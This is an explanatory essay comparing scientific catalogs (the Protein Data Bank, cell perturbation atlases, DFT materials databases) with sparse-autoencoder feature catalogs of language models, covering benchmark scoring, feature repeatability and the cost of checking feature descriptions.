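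In 2022, Outeiral and colleagues thought that evolution might have left faint traces of folding routes in related sequences. But in 2026, writing as couteiral, Outeiral argued that the order in which a chain folds left no signal in the sequence record, so no amount of sequence data would reveal it.

### Looking for knowledge inside protein models

AlphaFold's successors might still contain biological knowledge that their outputs don't show. Researchers have looked for it using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method borrowed from the study of language models. They have mostly applied SAEs to ESM-2, a family of protein language models.

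Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2 with 8 million parameters and extracted more than 10,000 features from each of its six layers. Protein researchers have a resource for checking such features that researchers on ordinary language models lack. Swiss-Prot, the expert-curated part of the UniProt database, marks the binding sites, domains and other known parts of many proteins. Simon and Zou compared each feature with 433 of these concepts and scored the match by

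F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here P is precision, the share of the feature's active positions that belong to the concept, and R is recall, the share of the concept that the feature detects. One feature was active at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. That low score seemed misleading, because the feature had detected every such domain in the test. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, which raised both its recall and its F1 to 1. This choice makes sense, but it means that a feature can get a perfect score while being active at very few of a domain's positions.

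In the best layer, 2,548 features scored above 0.5 for some concept, compared with at most 46 of the original neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched single types of amino acid. The biological features therefore came from what ESM-2 had learned and were not an artifact of the SAE.

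Some features were specific. Three responded to slightly different parts of the site where kinases, a large group of enzymes, bind their targets. Another identified one family of barrel-shaped membrane proteins almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998. Two related features responded to similar barrels more generally.

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained SAEs on the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 that ESMFold uses, in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their features matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 72 to 95 for the small model. Coverage was about 76% for domains but only about 15% for motifs (short sequence patterns). Adams and colleagues' InterProt project had also trained SAEs on smaller versions of ESM-2. Parsan and colleagues report that InterProt tested its features on new biological tasks.

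Because ESMFold takes the larger model's activations as input, Parsan and colleagues could change a feature and see how the predicted structure changed. They first checked that the SAE kept the information ESMFold needs. On 17 CASP proteins, ESMFold's average error was 2.9 Å when it received only the activations from ESM-2's last layer and 3.2 Å when it received the SAE's reconstruction of them. With no activations from ESM-2, the error was 15.1 Å.

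Parsan and colleagues then chose a feature that tracked how strongly amino acids avoid water and turned it down while ESMFold predicted the structure of myoglobin. The surface exposed to water grew by 31.5%, although the overall shape changed by only 2.76 Å. It grew even when ESMFold still had the correct sequence. So the feature affected the prediction, but a biochemist would have expected the result, since proteins tend to bury the parts that avoid water. They acknowledge that simpler methods might have achieved the same effect.

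Simon and Zou report that some features point to annotations missing from protein databases and to "potentially new protein motifs." Swiss-Prot concepts account for less than 20% of their features, which leaves many that could be new to biology. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe unlabeled features from proteins that activated them to different degrees. But a feature that matches nothing in Swiss-Prot could be a discovery, a quirk of the protein model or a product of the SAE. A plausible description doesn't settle which, so someone has to test the feature in a laboratory.

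Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) reach a similar assessment in their review, *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*. They list five roles that explanation methods could play in protein design: evaluator, multitasker, engineer, coach and teacher. They found that only the evaluator role had been widely adopted, with researchers mostly checking whether a model has picked up biology they already know. They also warn that there is no ground truth for how a model produces its outputs. Swiss-Prot can confirm that a feature coincides with a binding site, but not that the model uses the feature to recognize one.

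Researchers have since applied SAEs to AlphaFold 3 itself. *bish-bash-fold*, a 2026 conference paper, describes features from the part of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 that places atoms. The researchers removed aligned sequences and other inputs to see which features depended on them, and found that AlphaFold 3 was less sensitive than Boltz-2 to their removal. These results help explain when the models fail, which is useful to their designers, but they don't add to our knowledge of proteins.

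### What DeepMind counted as finished

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, most of the original authors had moved to other projects, including DeepMind's Gemini language models, and nearly a quarter had left the company. John Jumper and two AlphaFold colleagues were joining Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, said its strategy of organizing every project around one concrete goal had "evolved." DeepMind now also wants general systems that assist scientists and eventually automate some of their work.

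Moult told Randolph that the breakup was "not surprising." He thought DeepMind had chosen structure prediction because it offered a clear test of success, and that the company had passed it. But researchers still struggle to predict which shapes a protein will switch between and how other molecules will bind to it, and Moult said these problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet."

The breakup is better evidence of the company's priorities than of anything about biology, and a DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. But it shows how much a good benchmark can shape a project. CASP gave structure prediction a clear goal. There was no comparable contest for explaining how proteins fold, and couteiral says there are "pitifully few" experimental examples of folding routes to build one from.

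### Is accurate prediction a kind of understanding?

One view is that predicting structures without a theory of folding counts as understanding, or is at least a legitimate way to do science. Helliwell describes AlphaFold as a sign that a new scientific method, based on large data sets instead of hypotheses, has matured. Scientists judge theories largely by their predictions, and AlphaFold predicted structures better than any theory of folding had. AlphaFold may also lead to a theory. *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*, by Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani, suggests that the score AlphaFold learned for ranking structures could help explain the physical principles behind folding.

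On the other view, understanding means knowing why a protein has its shape. *Protein folding – seeing is deceiving* points out that Rosetta, coevolution methods and the first AlphaFold all succeeded by recognizing patterns, without a statistical theory of folding. Their success proves that the patterns exist but does not explain them.

This is partly a dispute about a word, but there is also a practical difference, because someone who understands a mechanism can say what would happen if part of it changed. For example, couteiral says a skilled chemist can look at the two relatives of doramapimod that differ by one methyl group and see that the extra group twists two of the molecule's rings out of line, forcing it into a shape that fits the protein much better. Physics-based calculations reproduce the twist and give a good estimate of the change in binding strength. Models like AlphaFold 3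 can't even predict how the molecule's position changes. They also tend to keep placing a drug in its binding site after researchers have destroyed the site. By this standard, they understand little about binding, even if their usual predictions are accurate.

People can use a reliable predicted structure to understand a protein, much as they use a measured one. A biologist who wants to know how an enzyme works may not care how AlphaFold arrived at its shape. That makes it hard to separate the archive's value as training data from its value to readers. A network trained on the PDB has predicted more than 200 million additional structures, and people still have to work out what most of those proteins do.

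## Have other scientific catalogs trained tools as good?

AlphaFold 2 is a biased example. People study the Protein Data Bank as a training set because a network trained on it succeeded. They would pay much less attention to a catalog that hadn't led to a useful tool. Anyone who looked only at famous successes might conclude that large catalogs usually lead to good tools, even if most don't.

Researchers in cell biology and materials science have also trained networks on large catalogs, with more mixed results. These two examples can show whether a large catalog guarantees success and what may have made proteins easier, but they are too few to show how often the approach works.

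### Recording how cells respond

A perturbation atlas records what happens inside cells when biologists change the activity of a gene. In the usual experiment, Perturb-seq, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a different gene up or down in each group of cells. They then count the RNA molecules in each cell to see how active its other genes are. Each record contains the cell type, the changed gene and a count for each of up to about 20,000 genes. The measurement destroys the cell, so biologists compare changed cells with similar untreated ones.

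Researchers use models to predict the counts for an experiment that is not in the training data. The experiment might involve a new gene, a new pair of genes, or a gene from the training data in a new type of cell. Many of the models are foundation models, large networks that are first trained on millions of ordinary cells. One of the earliest, Geneformer, was trained on about 30 million cells, according to Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026).

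### Neural networks against simple formulas

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with deliberately simple methods. Their first test used a line of human leukemia cells in which another group had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the networks on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the other 62 pairs. The simple method was to add the two separate effects:

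ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀.

Each y is the logarithm of a gene's RNA level, and y₀ is its value in untreated cells. If the value is 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 when gene A is turned up and 2.5 when gene B is, the formula predicts 3.5 for the pair. The formula uses no data on pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error.

The formula can't find pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum, so a network that could would still be useful. The data contained 5,035 such interactions out of a possible 124,000, and no network found them better than a baseline that assumed changing both genes would have no effect.

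The second test covered single genes that were absent from the training data, in three other data sets. One baseline predicted the average result of all the training experiments, whichever gene was changed. Another was a linear model,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b.

Y is the table of results, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each changed gene. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P describes each changed gene with another ten, W sets how the two descriptions combine, and b is the average result. None of the networks consistently beat either baseline.

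The same linear model consistently beat all the other methods when P was taken from perturbation experiments on a different cell line. Data on ordinary cells, which the foundation models had learned from, helped only slightly. The perturbation records therefore contained information about one another, but a linear model could use it at least as well as the networks. By contrast, AlphaFold 2 learned far more from the protein archive than earlier programs had.

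Earlier papers had reported better results partly because they used weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced one of the seven networks. For single genes, the paper compared the network with another network, a prediction of no change and a model of how genes regulate one another, but not with the average of the training experiments.

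Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four data sets, but others have found similar results. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten data sets. Foundation models do better on the measures used in some newer comparisons, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out."

Christina Theodoris, whose group built Geneformer, told the New York Times, in the article Infobae republished, that such comparisons miss the models' main value, which is to suggest ideas nobody had thought of. Geneformer had pointed to genes that might be used to treat heart disease, and experiments on heart cells supported the idea. A model can be useful in this way without being accurate on average, but a fair test would have to compare its suggestions with ones made by other means.

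### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, started an annual contest in 2025 to test these models on unpublished experiments. It modeled the contest on CASP. For the first round, Arc reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. It released some of the results for training and withheld the rest.

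Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three scores. One checked whether a model named the right genes as having changed, and another measured the average error over all genes. The third, the perturbation discrimination score (PDS), checked whether a prediction was closer to the right experiment than to the others. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) defines it as

PDS = 1 − (r − 1)/N,

where N is the number of experiments and r is the rank of the right one when all N are sorted by their distance from the prediction. If the right experiment is the fourth closest of 100, the score is 0.97.

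Contestants found that they could raise this score by multiplying their predictions by a large number. This worked because Arc measured distance by adding up the differences |x − y| over all genes, where x is the predicted change and y the measured one. When x is much larger in magnitude than y, |x − y| equals |x| minus y if x is positive, or |x| plus y if x is negative. The |x| term is the same for every experiment, so the ranking depends only on whether the prediction has the right signs. A model could therefore be badly wrong about the size of every change without losing points.

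Such predictions should have scored badly on average error, but nearly every model did worse on that measure than a simple baseline, and Arc did not penalize scores below the baseline. The leading teams therefore concentrated on the other two scores. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported that transformed random data sometimes scored higher than the best models. Arc replied that teams still had to capture real biology to identify the right genes. Turbine, a company that competed, also called the scores a reasonable first attempt in *How did we get a regression model to the top*, since the best measure depends on what the predictions are for.

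Arc concluded that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all the scores. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data.

### The 2026 results

The next round was harder because contestants received only untreated cells from each test line and a list of genes to turn down, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). They could train their models on any other data, and Arc ranked them by combining six scores.

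Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell competition and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a catalog of perturbations in more than 200 cell lines. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives Illumina's score as 0.44, compared with 0.33 for FlowState, which came second. The teams in second through seventh place scored within 0.02 of each other.

Illumina's lead doesn't show how much its larger catalog contributed, because it also used a different algorithm. FlowState was two independent researchers with no laboratory and no pretrained model. They assembled 222 public data sets from 128 studies and spent much of their effort making them comparable. The third-placed team, from Xaira Therapeutics, had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but the team combined the model's output with measured responses and corrected the result statistically.

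All top five teams started from measurements in other cells. Public screens of one cell line already covered 277 of the 300 test genes, so contestants mostly had to work out how a known response would differ in a new type of cell. They had limited success. DeepTech reports that Arc analyzed ten leading models in the validation round. Measured responses to the same change in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.55, while the models' predictions had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common better than how they differ. In that round, Illumina's model typically predicted that about 500 genes would change significantly, when the real number was usually between 22 and 44.

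The 2026 contest therefore doesn't overturn the 2025 comparison. The clearest challenge to it is Google DeepMind's *CellGemma*, which announces an open model trained on more than 564 million cell states. Google DeepMind says the model beat the average response on all 32 of its tests and captured nearly 50% more of the biological signal. These are the developer's own results, and the average is a weaker baseline than the linear model that drew on another cell line. In the laboratory, several drugs CellGemma selected raised the level of a target protein on thyroid cancer cells, and engineered immune cells could then kill the cancer cells. The announcement gives no success rate for drugs chosen another way, so the experiment shows that CellGemma can find useful candidates but not that it finds them more often than a biologist would.

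### Crystals and computed energies

The Materials Project, an open materials science database that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory started in 2011, lists crystals together with their calculated energies. The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics that works with the density of electrons instead of following each one. These calculated energies serve as training labels, whereas the labels in the PDB came from experiments. A network trained on them learns to imitate the DFT calculation with much less computation, but it also learns the calculation's errors.

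The main target is stability. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy:

ΔE = E_crystal − E_best mixture.

Suppose a new crystal has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom and the best competing mixture has −0.95. Then ΔE is −0.05, and the crystal should not break down into the mixture. If someone later finds a competitor at −1.02, the crystal is no longer stable by this definition.

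DeepMind's GNoME is the best-known attempt to use such a catalog. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) trained their first networks on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project. They used the networks to screen many candidates, checked the promising ones with DFT, and added the results to the training set. By the end, the networks predicted energies to within about 0.011 eV per atom on average, and when they were given full structures, DFT calculations confirmed that more than 80% of the crystals they selected were stable. The project found 2.2 million crystals that were stable relative to previously known materials. About 381,000 of these remained stable when they were also compared with the other new crystals.

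DFT supplied both the training labels and the check, so this success shows that the networks imitated DFT well. Experiments provided a smaller check. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, which suggests that many of the predictions are realistic, though GNoME did not lead to those discoveries.

Chemists disputed the value of the rest. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. The networks' target was low energy, which a material can have without being useful or easy to make. The critics were not objecting to the networks' accuracy.

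Another problem was that many real crystals are disordered, meaning that two elements share the same positions at random, while a standard DFT calculation assigns one element to each position. A program can therefore propose an ordered crystal as new when the real material is a known disordered one. In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) argued that none of them was new, and that most of the supposed successes were probably known disordered materials.

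Later models predict the computed target better. In 2024, Meta released OMat24, a collection of more than 110 million DFT calculations, and models trained on it reached an F1 score above 0.9 at identifying stable crystals on Matbench Discovery, a standard benchmark. But the difficulty with novelty has recurred. Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes crystals with requested properties, led to a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen whose measured stiffness was within 20% of the requested value. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in 2025 that the material was a disordered compound known since 1972 and present in MatterGen's training data.

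### What made proteins easier

Protein structure was an unusually good target for prediction. Most proteins in the archive have one main shape, and biologists could use an accurate prediction of it almost like a measured structure. A cell's response varies between cell types and between individual cells, so Arc needed six scores to describe a good prediction. A material's stability is as well defined as a protein's structure, but it is only one of the things a chemist wants.

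The records also differ in quality. Crystallographers can usually locate a protein's backbone with an error that is a small fraction of those AlphaFold 2's predecessors made. Many single-cell methods capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules, according to the company Cellular Intelligence. Its founders studied how measurement noise affects training and found that adding more cells may not make up for this loss. Even an exhaustive atlas has to trade coverage against precision. Illumina plans to turn 20,000 genes up and down in 250 types of cell, a total of 10 million experiments. If the finished atlas contains a billion cells, each experiment will have about 100, a tenth of the number Arc measured for each gene in its 2025 contest. DFT energies have almost no random noise, but DFT's approximations can make them wrong in the same direction for whole groups of materials.

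Cell biologists now have a blind test, but it is only two years old and Arc has already had to replace its scoring. When AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, the contest had been running for 26 years and had used the same main score for most of that time. Materials scientists can compare models on public sets of DFT results, but chemists have to make the materials to test whether they exist, and they can do that for only a tiny share of the candidates.

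The largest difference may be how much scientists can learn about one record from the others. Evolution had produced many related versions of most proteins, and their sequences were cheap to collect and contained evidence about structure. Materials have no evolutionary history, but scientists can calculate the energy of almost any crystal they choose, which let GNoME's designers add data where their networks were weakest. In cell biology, a gene's effect in one cell line is a useful but imperfect guide to its effect in another, and biologists have to measure the rest because no theory can calculate it. In October 2026, a group of American agencies, research organizations and technology companies committed $1.8 billion to producing open biological data for AI models, according to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026).

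## What do catalogs of neural-network parts contain?

A neural network is much easier to measure than a cell. Researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat a run as often as they like and change one number at a time, all without damaging the network. The difficulty is in deciding which parts of the network to catalog and checking whether each description is right.

### Making an entry

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built its catalog of Gemma 3, a family of language models that anyone can download. The team first ran text through the models and saved the activations at three places in every layer: the output of attention, which moves information between words; the output of the feed-forward network, which processes each word separately; and the residual stream, the running total that passes from one layer to the next.

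They then trained separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for each place. The standard SAE penalizes the total size of the entries in its code z, which also shrinks entries it needs. McDougall and colleagues instead penalize the number of entries that are not zero, written ‖z‖₀:

L = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

As before, h is the activations and D(z) is their reconstruction. The SAE learns a threshold for each feature during training, and the encoder sets any value below it to zero. In the final version, the penalty grows as the number of active features moves away from a target, such as 10 or 100.

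In an invented example, h has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). At the end of the phrase "a blue square," h is (1.9, 2.4). The SAE can rebuild this exactly as 1.9 times the first direction plus 2.4 times the second. With two active features and λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The SAE can instead use 3 times the third direction, which gives (1.8, 2.4). The squared error is then 0.01, and with one active feature the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. Training therefore favors the single feature, even though its reconstruction is slightly worse.

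To label the third feature, researchers give a language model the passages that most activate the feature, usually with some that don't activate it, and ask for a short description. Suppose the description is "blue squares."

The last step is to score the description on new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, had a language model read only the description and predict how active the neuron would be at each point in a text. They then compared the predictions with the real activations. For the invented feature, the results might be:

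| New text | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| a blue square | 4 | 4 |
| a blue box | 4 | 2 |
| a square blue tile | 2 | 4 |
| a red circle | 0 | 0 |
| an old song | 0 | 0 |

One measure of the match is the correlation,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²],

where a stands for the real activations, s for the predicted ones, and a bar for an average. Both averages are 2, the top of the fraction is 12 and the bottom is 16, so the description scores 0.75.

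McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test, in which the language model only has to pick out the texts that activate the feature. If it picked the square and the tile but missed the box, it would be right about four of the five texts and score 0.8.

### From neurons to millions of features

OpenAI published an early large-scale catalog in May 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* announced descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The Decoder gives an example: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment." Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and OpenAI found that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

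By 2024, the larger projects were cataloging SAE features instead of neurons. Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, other researchers could not record its activations to check the entries. DeepMind's first Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs, avoided this problem by using an open model, Gemma 2. *Llama Scope* (2024) added 256 SAEs for one of Meta's open models.

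Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers ten models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each of the three places in every layer has four SAEs, two with about 16,000 features and two with about 262,000. That makes 12 SAEs and nearly 1.7 million features per layer. The largest model has more than 50 layers, so a single version of it has over 80 million features. Google DeepMind (2025) says the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

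The 80 million features represent fewer than 80 million different concepts, because the four SAEs at each place describe the same activations, and McDougall and colleagues found that features in different layers often represented more or less the same thing. They also trained transcoders, which reproduce what a feed-forward network does to its input instead of describing a single set of activations, and crosscoders, which are designed to find features spread over several layers. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next.

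Alibaba's Qwen team released a narrower catalog in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, but only the residual stream. Its published dimensions imply about 37 million features in total, with at most about 164,000 per layer.

The Qwen team often uses features without describing them first. To find a feature for a language or a style, it compares average activations on examples with and without that property. In one case, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by activation, found one associated with Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. This is only one selected case, but changing a feature and observing the output provides evidence that a written description cannot.

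People can browse many of these catalogs on Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Each feature's page shows the texts that activate it most, the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and how often it is active. Users can also test a feature on their own text. In October 2026, users could search over 50 million features and other directions on the site. Gemma Scope 2 contains more than that for its largest model alone, so even the main public index leaves out most of the features that researchers have extracted.

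### Training the same SAE twice

Two laboratories that measure the same stable protein normally find the same fold. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests whether SAE training is as repeatable. It compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had about 32,000 features, and both processed the same text in the same order, so they differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights.

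The features come out in a different order each time, so Paulo and Belrose used a standard matching algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other. They measured how alike two directions u and v were by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

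Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% were shared for a larger SAE with 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B. The cutoff of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, but the similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so a slightly different cutoff probably would not change the result much.

Training more SAEs uncovered more of the missing features, but slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

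Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A single training run therefore misses some features that people would find meaningful.

How repeatable the features are depends partly on the type of SAE. Many recent SAEs, including Qwen-Scope's, keep a fixed number of the largest entries in z and set the rest to zero. The older kind, which penalizes the total size of the entries, was more repeatable. Earlier studies, using smaller dictionaries on GPT-2, had found over 90% of features shared between runs. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Adding features to make a catalog more exhaustive therefore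 makes it less likely that another run would find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so its users could not test for this problem. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra runs with different seeds for some of its SAEs, so researchers can check whether a feature from one run also appears in another. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list instability between seeds as a failure mode of SAEs.

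### Changing the size of the dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a larger dictionary contains everything in a smaller one plus some rarer features. If so, researchers could keep increasing the size until they had every feature. The test used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features each.

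Researchers added features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructed the activations better, the added feature contained something new. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature repeated information the smaller SAE already had. New features usually had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were missing from the SAE half its size, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure."

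The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, as expected. But many of the larger dictionary's other features resembled two or more features in the smaller one, as if the SAE had merged them. In the invented example, the third direction, (0.6, 0.8), could stand for "blue square," and the first two for "blue" and "square." The "blue square" direction has a similarity of 0.6 to "blue" and 0.8 to "square." Merging them reduces the loss because one active feature replaces two. A large enough dictionary may learn a separate feature for every combination of color and shape, even if the model represents color and shape separately.

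To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. This "meta-SAE" had only 2,304 features and described each original direction with about four of them. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-SAE features for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

To check whether these breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features the parts came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. "Einstein" may be partly a combination of those other features, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions.

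No dictionary size stood out as the right one. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, so it was still falling slowly at the largest size. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that works best for a given task. They studied only two language models, and none of their SAEs was as large as Anthropic's.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features are always active together in the training text, an SAE cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. Changing the SAE's size does not remove this limit. An engineer could add text in which the features occur separately, but would first have to suspect that there were two features.

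### Can better SAEs fix this?

Some newer methods address parts of the problem. Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary also has to reconstruct the activations on its own. This encourages the SAE to keep general features, which more specific ones might otherwise absorb. DeepMind also briefly trained some of the SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations, to make their features more likely to affect the model's output.

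These methods might produce more useful features, but they don't establish that a network has only one correct set. Paulo and Belrose think SAEs can be useful without finding one, as do Leask and colleagues. SAEs can also preserve most of a model's predictive performance. Setting GPT-2's activations to zero makes its predictions worse. When Leask and colleagues instead replaced the activations with the reconstruction from their smallest SAE, they avoided 91.5% of that drop in performance. With their largest SAE, they avoided 98%. Several different dictionaries can therefore be good summaries of the same activations.

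By its second release, the DeepMind team had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It was more interested in whether existing SAEs could solve practical problems, such as explaining why a model misbehaves, and whether they could do so better than simpler methods.

### Are the descriptions accurate?

Even if a feature is real and repeatable, its description may be wrong. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe all the features in two of their Pythia SAEs, then tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The descriptions scored 0.72 on average, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A quarter of them scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

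A high score can also be misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They first checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its description and only those. They then changed the neuron's activation to see whether this affected how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores from OpenAI's method had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy."

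Part of the trouble was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. SAE features may be easier to describe. But OpenAI acknowledged that its descriptions cover what makes a neuron active, not what the neuron does next, and descriptions of features have the same limit. Two neurons that are active on periods would get the same description and the same score even if one makes the model capitalize the next word and the other counts sentences.

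OpenAI found that descriptions improved when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its answer, and that more capable models wrote better descriptions. In 2023, GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people OpenAI hired. Models have improved a great deal since, so the early scores probably understate what is possible now. But even a better model would need evidence about a neuron's effects to solve the problem with the neuron that is active on periods.

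### What human checking costs

Language models write most of the descriptions and also grade them, so the graders may miss the same things the writers did. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of having people check descriptions of neurons in models that classify images.

Earlier studies usually showed people the images that most activated a neuron and asked whether the description fit. This measures only recall, the share of activating images that the description covers. A description like "an object" would fit nearly all of them and still be useless. A proper check also needs images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all, so Oikarinen and colleagues measured the correlation between the neuron's activation and the description's fit over all the images. They estimated that having three people judge every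 image would cost about $600 per neuron-description pair.

The people doing the checking also make mistakes. In a trial with easy concepts such as "lizard," workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 images showed a lizard, one worker would label about 9 of them correctly but would also see lizards in about 129 of the other 990.

Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost in two steps. They used a cheap image model to guess which images were likely to contain the concept, and mostly showed people the images with the largest effect on the correlation. They corrected for this uneven sampling afterward. This reduced the cost about thirtyfold. They then combined the votes using Bayes' rule instead of a simple majority. If 1% of images contain the concept and people make errors 13% of the time, the probability that an image contains it after y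 yes votes and n no votes is

P = 0.01 × 0.87ʸ × 0.13ⁿ / (0.01 × 0.87ʸ × 0.13ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.13ʸ × 0.87ⁿ).

Two yes votes and one no make a majority but give a probability of only about 6%, and even three yes votes give only about 75%. This second step cut the cost by roughly another factor of five, and the study's total fell from $108,000 to $720, or about $4 per description.

They then compared several ways of describing neurons. The best method overall, which did not use a language model, described a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. This suits neurons that respond to more than one thing.

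At $4 per description, it would cost about $1.2 million to have people check descriptions of all the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and about $200 million to check one for each of the 50 million directions on Neuronpedia. Checks on text would probably cost more, because people take longer to read a passage than to recognize a lizard in an image, and some features would need an expert, such as a lawyer for the one about court citations. Even so, a check would cost far less than determining a protein structure, which costs roughly $100,000 on average. But a check shows only whether the description fits the feature's activations, not whether another SAE would find the same feature.

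### A protein and a feature side by side

Paulo and Belrose found a feature in Pythia that is active on percent signs, number 14931 in the first SAE. It is a useful comparison with the protein G domain because they also reported its counterpart in a second run.

| Field | Protein G domain in the PDB | Feature 14931 in an SAE for Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A chain of 56 amino acids that exists in nature | A direction in the activations of one layer |
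| Identifier | A code that all biologists use | A position in one dictionary; its counterpart in the second run is number 5456 |
| Main data | Coordinates of each atom, in ångströms | Two lists of numbers, the encoder and decoder directions |
| Matching input | The amino-acid sequence | Passages that activate the feature |
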